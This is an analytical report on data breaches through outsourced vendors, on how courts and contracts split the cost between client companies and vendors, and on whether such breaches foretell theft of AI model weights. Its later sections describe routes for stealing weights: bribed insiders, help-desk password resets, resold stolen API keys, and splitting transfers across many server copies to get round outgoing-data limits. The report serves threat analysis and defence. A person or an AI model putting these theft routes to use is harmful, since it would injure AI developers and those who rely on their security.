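The evidence that a TaskUs agent sold Maini's data is weaker than the award suggests. His loss came eight months before the thefts alleged in the main lawsuit against TaskUs, and almost a year before the date Coinbase gives. Maini's expert testified that the attacker must have had inside information and that the risk from TaskUs had existed for years. Coinbase had told Maini that support workers had accessed his data, and the details in its notice matched what the attacker knew. But the same expert thought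 Maini's email had probably been compromised, and his emails could have revealed a good deal about his Coinbase account.

Ruffalo held it against Coinbase that it had not investigated the theft. That was fair, since only Coinbase could have checked which agents had opened Maini's account in 2023 and early 2024. But the lack of an investigation does not prove that an agent sold the record. Ruffalo also wrote that Coinbase's notice covered passwords and private keys, though his earlier summary of the notice mentions neither.

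The award has little value as a precedent. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts or other arbitrators, and Ruffalo relied on "broad principles of justice and equity", even if a court would not have allowed the same relief. But his reasoning would be expensive for Coinbase if other arbitrators followed it. He saw no good reason for the company to refund losses from late 2024 and early 2025 but not earlier losses that TaskUs staff had caused, which could extend its promise of refunds to several more years of scams.

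### Why some customers sued only TaskUs

Most of the suits against Coinbase have gone to arbitration, according to Blockworks, probably because of a clause in its user agreement. Arbitration is private, and each customer may have to bring a separate case. Maini got a good result in arbitration, but his claim took a three-day hearing and 309 exhibits.

The law firm Greenbaum Olbrantz sued TaskUs but not Coinbase. It argued that if it named Coinbase, the company would ask the court to send the case to arbitration. Even if the judge refused, Coinbase could appeal and might halt the case in the meantime. A rival group of lawyers wanted one combined case against both companies and said they had enough experience to deal with Coinbase's arbitration clause.

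Suing TaskUs avoids one obstacle but creates others. TaskUs made no direct promises to Coinbase's customers, so the plaintiffs have to argue that it owed them a duty anyway. According to Bloomberg Tax's summary, their first complaint alleged negligence, breach of an implied contract and violations of California privacy and competition law. TaskUs also has less money than Coinbase to pay a large judgment.

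The cases against Coinbase and TaskUs have since become harder to separate. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* addressed a request to bring the suits against Coinbase together. It covered 11 cases in four federal districts and mentioned eight more. The litigation went to New York, where a judge said in September 2025 that TaskUs would be a "major participant", according to *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (Brush, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase wanted the suit against TaskUs included and that TaskUs opposed this. Coinbase had an obvious interest in having its former vendor as a co-defendant. On January 8, 2026, TaskUs filed its reply in support of a motion to dismiss the suit permanently, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor.

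After the earlier theft from Ledger's customers, a suit against Ledger's subcontractor Shopify and Shopify's own subcontractor, TaskUs, ended in a 2025 settlement for an undisclosed sum, Blockworks reports.

In February 2025 Judge Edward Chen ruled that Ledger had to face the claims it had tried to get dismissed, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the company knowingly broke its own privacy policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ledger Must Face Claims it Failed to Safeguard Consumer Data* (2025). A client company can therefore be sued over its own promises even when the thieves worked for a subcontractor's subcontractor.

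### Clorox's claim against Cognizant

Clorox is suing Cognizant for $380 million, alleging that the vendor's help-desk agents gave a caller new passwords without checking who was calling. The lawsuit is the best public test of whether a client company can make its vendor pay, since such disputes usually stay private.

Clorox and its vendor signed a contract in 2013 that capped damages and excluded consequential losses, which are indirect results of a failure, such as lost sales. The exclusion may matter more than the cap, because Clorox says repairs account for only $49 million of the $380 million it claims. If the other $331 million counts as consequential, Clorox could lose 87 percent of its claim before the cap applies.

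But the contract made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties to protect data, so the court refused to strike out the $380 million claim at the outset, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, an analysis by the law firm Hunton. The court also treated resetting passwords and MFA as critical security functions rather than low-level administrative work, which Hunton thought would worry service providers.

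This weakens Cognizant's main defence, that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks. To show gross negligence, Clorox also argues that no "elaborate ploy" had fooled Cognizant and that the caller had simply asked, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The agents' mistake would have been easier to excuse if the caller had given a convincing story and the right personal details.

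In March 2026 the judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its suit against Cognizant proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The dismissed claim may have concerned the Cognizant team leader's message that staff had been trained in the new procedure. Cognizant can now argue that the message was at worst careless.

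The court has not yet decided whether Cognizant was grossly negligent. Cognizant blames Clorox's own "inept" security. In a California negligence case, a jury can reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If it put that share at 40 percent, a $380 million loss would become a $228 million award. SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* reports Clorox's allegation that Cognizant made the damage worse by mishandling its response after Clorox found the intruder. The jury would also have to consider that allegation.

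Cognizant's February 2026 report lists the lawsuits that could seriously harm its finances, and Clorox's is not among them. Cognizant says it discloses a material loss whenever one is reasonably possible, so it presumably thought a loss from the Clorox case was unlikely or too small to matter to a company of its size. But it filed the report about six weeks before the judge let most of the case proceed.

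### Suits against vendors that hold the data

A vendor is easier to sue if it kept the stolen data on its own systems. Cognizant faces a second group of cases through TriZetto, its healthcare software business. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri is handling 19 suits, consolidated in June 2026, which accuse TriZetto of failing to protect personal information and giving inadequate notice of a breach. In October the court issued an order on preliminary discovery, in which each side must give the other its evidence.

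The training-data vendor Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 2026. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, says the breach exposed biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored them and shared their data. They could win on those points even if Mercor's security was reasonable, because they would be challenging its decision to collect the data.

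Mercor may be unable to pass the cost on to anyone, because it traced the breach to LiteLLM, and free software of this kind usually comes with a licence that disclaims all liability. Mercor's contractors dealt directly with the company, so they have a clearer party to sue than Coinbase's customers. Some of those customers had to choose between suing Coinbase, which had an arbitration clause, and suing a vendor they had never heard of.

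### Whether clients bear most of the cost

The known outcomes suggest that client companies pay far more than their vendors:

| Breach | Known cost to the client company | Known consequence for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | $18.5 million to the states | No payment by Fazio known |
| Capital One, 2019 | A regulator's fine and $190 million to customers | Amazon faced senators' criticism and a lawsuit by customers |
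| Ledger, 2020 | A lawsuit by customers | Undisclosed settlement by Shopify and TaskUs |
| Okta, 2022 | A lawsuit by shareholders | Sitel lost the contract |
| Clorox, 2023 | $380 million by its own estimate, with $100 million recovered from insurers | Lawsuit against Cognizant continues |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | $307 million in one quarter | TaskUs lost the contract and faces class actions |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | £131.3 million in direct costs as well as lost profit, with £100 million recovered from insurers | Third party never named |

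The comparison is biased, though, because the table shows nearly all of the large payments by clients but perhaps only a few of those by vendors. Regulators announce their fines, American judges have to approve class settlements in open court, and listed companies report large losses to investors. But a vendor that compensates a client can usually do so in secret, perhaps through a discount or free work.

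The vendor Cognizant says in its annual report that it has historically made no material payments under its indemnities to clients and others. The statement is broad, because these indemnities cover many kinds of claim besides data breaches. But a payment of several million dollars might not be material to a company this large, and the statement does not cover a client's direct claim for its own losses, such as Clorox's.

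Liability caps are a stronger reason to think that clients pay most of the cost of large breaches. If a contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the client bears more than half of any loss that exceeds twice those fees. For a help-desk contract worth $5 million a year, that is any loss above $10 million, far less than Clorox or Marks & Spencer lost. This calculation depends only on whether the cap holds, not on information that companies keep secret. In a small breach, however, the vendor might pay for everything without reaching the cap, and few people outside the two companies would hear about it.

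Insurers then cover some of the clients' costs and, as far as the companies have disclosed, recovered none of that money from the vendors. An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over the client's right to sue. Pogorelec quotes a warning that one supplier's breach can lead to dozens or even hundreds of insurance claims, so insurers have more reason than any single client to pursue a careless vendor.

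Vendors also lose business after a breach, but the loss is hard to measure. Coinbase (2026) reported that its customer support costs, excluding its own employees and professional services, fell from $125 million in the first half of 2025 to $61 million in the first half of 2026. Some of the drop may have come from taking work away from outsourcers, but Coinbase also had fewer active customers. The report's legal section doesn't mention the suits over the breach or any money recovered from TaskUs.

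Clients therefore probably bear most of the cost of large breaches, although nobody can calculate their exact share. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of ordinary breaches. These figures also leave out the losses of the people whose data leaked, since $1.90 would not pay for an hour spent dealing with identity fraud.

### The case for each side

The argument for holding client companies responsible is that they choose the vendor, decide what its staff can see, and benefit from the savings. Target could have separated its cash registers from its billing system regardless of what Fazio did, and Coinbase could have hidden customers' balances from agents who did not need them. If vendors had to pay for every breach, their clients would have less reason to take such precautions. Customers also chose to trust the client company and may not know that the vendor exists.

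Vendors hire, train and supervise the people who make the mistakes. Clorox says it gave Cognizant a procedure and met its managers every week, but it could not listen to every call. If clients had to pay the full cost of a breach, a vendor could save money on training and supervision and win contracts by charging less than more careful competitors.

*HR Software Loophole* proposes that courts refuse to enforce some liability caps when a vendor has been grossly negligent or the cap conflicts with public policy. It also proposes letting employers sued under certain employment laws bring in the software vendor to share the damages. Both proposals concern personnel software, but the first would apply equally well to help desks and support centres.

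The main objection to full liability is the price. In the earlier example, a breach cost $100 million under a contract worth $5 million a year. If the chance of such a breach were one in 500 each year, full liability would cost the vendor $200,000 a year on average, or 4 percent of its fee. A large outsourcer could add that to its price, but a small one could go bankrupt in the year of a breach, leaving the client with the loss anyway. Full liability might therefore drive out small vendors and concentrate more clients at a few large ones, where a single breach does more damage.

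Limiting the exception to gross negligence avoids much of this problem, because a vendor can protect itself by following basic procedures. It also seems fairest to let victims recover everything from the client company, as European law often allows, and let the client then recover from the vendor the losses its failures caused. If an agent needed 2,000 customer records for the job but could open 50,000, and sold them all, the client should bear much of the loss on the other 48,000. The two companies would still need good logs to work out who owed what, and in a case like Okta's, some of the evidence would be on the vendor's computer.

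## Whether these breaches predict theft of AI model weights

Nobody has publicly reported a vendor breach that led to the theft of a leading AI developer's complete model weights, so anyone who predicts one from the earlier cases is arguing from thefts of other things, such as card numbers, source code and chat transcripts. The harm would also be different, because a developer cannot recall weights once somebody has copied them, while compensation can make up for some of the harm from a leaked customer record.

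*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The report also set out a framework for who might steal weights and how.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

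RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It used the interviews and published cases to list 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. It sorted attackers into five levels by their resources and defined five matching levels of security, so a system at security level 3 should probably stop attackers up to level 3. This table's comparisons with known breaches are approximate, and RAND did not make them.

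| Level | Attackers, as RAND describes them | Comparable vendor breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Thompson's scan of millions of AWS addresses |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | The tampered library that reached Mercor |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Lapsus$, Scattered Spider, the bribed Coinbase agents |
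| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Cloud Hopper |
| 5 | The most capable states pursuing their top priorities | None known |

RAND's list of attack methods includes social engineering, bribes, exposed credentials, vendors with access to information, and extra copies of data in less secure places, all of which appear in the earlier cases. RAND included a method only if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The evidence could come from attacks on any digital system, so a method's presence on the list does not show that anyone has used it to steal weights. The experts scored each method's feasibility against an average technology company with basic security, so a high score does not mean that the method would work against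 a well-defended AI developer.

RAND's recommended defences first address insiders at level 3. At that level, RAND also recommends that a developer monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including "the air conditioners", which would cover a contractor like the one in the Target breach.

### The case for prediction

AI developers depend on some of the same firms that attackers have used to reach other companies. OpenAI's list of data processors includes TaskUs, which employed some of the agents who sold Coinbase's records, and Okta, whose support tools attackers entered in 2022 and again in 2023. Mercor worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at the same time. A gang that has learned to recruit an outsourcer's agents can try the same approach on agents who serve a different client.

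Help desks may be a greater danger, because they can give callers access to the accounts of employees who have far more access than any outside worker. At Clorox, a caller allegedly needed five calls to get from one employee's account to that of a colleague in IT security. If a caller took over the account of an engineer who could read an AI developer's weights, the help-desk agent's own lack of access would not protect the weights. OpenAI's list covers firms that process customers' data, so it would not show whether an outside company runs the help desk for OpenAI's own staff.

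Criminals have also taken valuable technology when they could reach it. Lapsus$ took Nvidia's designs, though it had no obvious use for them except extortion. A similar group would presumably copy weights too, and a developer might fear the publication of its weights more than the publication of its customers' addresses. The theft of incomplete weights from Fireworks may be an early example of intruders taking weights because they could reach them, since these intruders seem to have been looking mainly for access to models.

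State hackers have also broken in through vendors. The Cloud Hopper group used managed service providers for years to steal from chosen companies, and a spy who wanted one developer's weights could do the same. China's AI companies want the abilities of American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of sending American models millions of requests to copy their abilities. The agencies consider this copying the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

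A thief who stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

### The case against

Breaches through vendors mostly expose data that the vendors need for their work, and few vendors need model weights. Coinbase's support agents needed to open customer records, but support agents at an AI developer have no comparable reason to open the weights. RAND pointed out that even employees who use the weights every day seldom need to copy them. A developer can therefore require these employees to work through software that runs the model without releasing the files.

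Companies that store or run models are the main exception. An intruder at a cloud host might need little lateral movement to reach a client's weights. RAND also considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, where the developer has less control. Copies of the same weights may exist in separate systems for training, research and public use. For security level 2 and above, RAND recommends keeping the copies in a small number of monitored systems, but outsiders cannot easily check how many copies a developer has.

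The size of model weights protects them less than it seems to. RAND wrote that leading models took up terabytes and that this made theft easier to notice. But the group that claimed to have Mercor's data said it had up to four terabytes. If that is true, an attacker can take a large model's worth of data from a company that is not watching for it.

Chinese companies may also have less need to steal weights if they can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers to ordinary requests. NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, including proxies known as "transfer stations", to avoid detection and get around geographic restrictions. Distillation would be of little use for copying an unreleased model, so a state that wanted the newest model would still have a reason to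 steal it.

The public record is also a poor guide to what spies do. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public learned of the Okta compromise because extortionists posted screenshots, which a spy would not do. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not seen the kind of hacking groups that states back attack leading models directly, although private companies often tried to extract the abilities of Google's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google might not have detected a successful attack.

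### The market for stolen model access

Criminals can make money from AI models without stealing weights. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes attackers who run large language models (LLMs) on other companies' accounts. Victims in finance, retail, technology and transport received the bills.

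The attackers usually start with a stolen API key, cloud credential or session token. They then expand their permissions and search the victim's systems for more credentials, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Some got their first credentials from public code on GitHub. A company that doesn't use AI can still become a victim, because in several cases the attackers switched on model services the victim had never activated, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*.

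Some attackers use the stolen access themselves, and others sell it. Resellers run gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and forward paying customers' requests through them. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in that much, so it probably earned far less than the victim lost.

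Losses can build up quickly. Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and in one case attackers made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. One attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to avoid the victim's controls, while watching the charges on the victim's billing page.

Google sells security services, and companies that call in Mandiant probably have worse incidents than most. Even so, this market gives criminals a good reason to prefer stolen access over stolen weights. A stolen key can earn money the same day, while weights earn nothing until someone runs them on many expensive chips or pays to keep them private. Muncaster notes that attackers also rent chips on their victims' accounts. A gang might therefore not have to pay for the chips, but it would lose them as soon as the victim noticed the bill.

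Google expects criminals to favour this business over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, which Thompson did in 2019. Greig reports that Fireworks attributed its own breaches to the same wave of attacks.

### The listening device at OpenAI

The suspect in the most prominent recent spying case at an AI developer was an employee, not an outside worker. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that he allegedly plugged a listening device into a television in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and product plans. OpenAI's staff found the device on September 30. The company said its AI models helped it identify who had planted the device, and a hidden camera allegedly filmed Alfozan checking it.

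Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, not with stealing files. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He did not enter a plea at his first hearing.

Whether he was working for a government is also unproven. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family as a sign that he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). That contact may be a reason to refuse bail, but it does not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia ordered the recording. The judge kept him in custody, but he was later released on a $1 million bond. In late November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, with a hearing due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged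 OpenAI Spy*.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the arrest by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls might also have mattered at Google, where an employee, Linwei Ding, allegedly moved AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against him in March 2024.

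Both prosecutions concern information about a company's technology and plans, which can be much easier to take than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, explains that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It identifies 44 methods of stealing such knowledge. Experts consulted for the study rated methods that rely on people, including employees who talk too freely, as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

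Techniques may also stay useful for longer than a particular set of weights. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival with its own data centres could use a stolen technique to train several generations of models, while a stolen model would soon fall behind. But weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

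Employees may be better recruits for a spy than vendors' staff, because they know more and can enter the rooms where executives talk. But two prosecutions are too few to establish this, and a company may be more likely to catch spies in its own offices than at an outsourcer abroad.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

Suppose an attacker can read one terabyte of model weights and send it out over a connection of one gigabit per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the copy would take about 2.2 hours. In the Okta case, the attackers controlled the support engineer's computer for 25 minutes. In that time, the same connection could carry about 188 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the weights.

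This assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout and carries no other traffic, and that the thief does not compress the file. A real model may be several times larger, but a thief might shrink it first, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. That would reduce the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the transfer to about 33 minutes, though the model would probably work slightly less well.

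The calculation also holds only if the attacker can read the weights, which matters far more than the speed of the connection. The intruders in the Okta case could not have downloaded a customer's database even with far more than 25 minutes, because the engineer's role did not allow it. The role Thompson stole let her read Capital One's files, and nearly four months passed between the first time she copied them and the email that exposed her.

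Even if an attacker gets permission to read the weights, a limit on outgoing data can make theft very slow. RAND's security level 4 includes hardware that enforces such a limit. The limit can be strict because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a group of servers produces 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about four bytes each. Its answers need only 1.6 megabits a second, so the developer could limit the connection to 2 megabits a second without slowing the service. A thief who did not want to disrupt the answers could then use only the remaining 0.4 megabits a second.

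| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 2 megabits a second, the whole limited connection | 46 days |
| 0.4 megabits a second, the spare capacity | 231 days |
| 11 gigabytes every two weeks, as in the Target theft | About 3.5 years |

The limit has to cover all the machines that hold a copy. If a developer had 100 groups of servers, each with a copy and its own limit, a thief could take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in a little over two days. A limit on the public service would not protect another copy on a research system with an open connection. A service that produces video would need a much looser limit than one that produces text.

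### The way in, the attacker and the asset

Predicting that someone will steal model weights through a vendor means predicting how the attacker will get in, who they will be and what they will take. The vendor breaches are much better evidence of how an attacker will get in than of the other two.

Attackers will very probably keep getting into AI developers' systems and data through vendors, stolen credentials and deceived or bribed people. The breaches at Mercor and Fireworks and the reported misuse of Claude Mythos Preview all fit this pattern. An attacker who wants weights would probably do better to go through a company that hosts or runs models, or to impersonate an employee who works on them, than to go through a call centre. One confirmed case in which a help-desk reset gave an attacker access to a machine that held weights would greatly strengthen this prediction. It would look weaker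 if developers investigated several attempted thefts and traced most of them to flaws in their own software or to employees acting without outside help.

Criminal gangs carried out most of the known vendor breaches, but a state is more likely to steal a leading developer's weights. States can wait for years, can pay for the chips to run a stolen model, and do not have to find a buyer. A gang that came across weights would probably take them mainly for extortion. Criminals would look like a greater threat if one demanded a ransom and proved the theft with a genuine sample of a leading model's weights, or if such weights went on sale in a criminal market. An indictment describing state hackers who searched a vendor's network for weights would be strong evidence of the threat from states. A few more years without such news should change the estimate only slightly, because successful espionage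 often stays secret.

The asset stolen is the hardest of the three to predict from these cases. The next breach at an AI developer's vendor will most likely expose personal data, credentials, training material or access to a model. Weights are less likely to be stolen, except at firms that host or train models. The risk would look higher if Fireworks disclosed that its "incomplete" weights included a nearly finished model that a customer had trained from scratch, or if developers began to place their weights with many more outside hosts. Spending limits and better protection of API keys could also raise the risk, because criminals who could no longer resell access would have more reason to look for weights. The risk would look lower if investigators of several deep intrusions at hosting companies found that the attackers could have copied clients' weights but did not.
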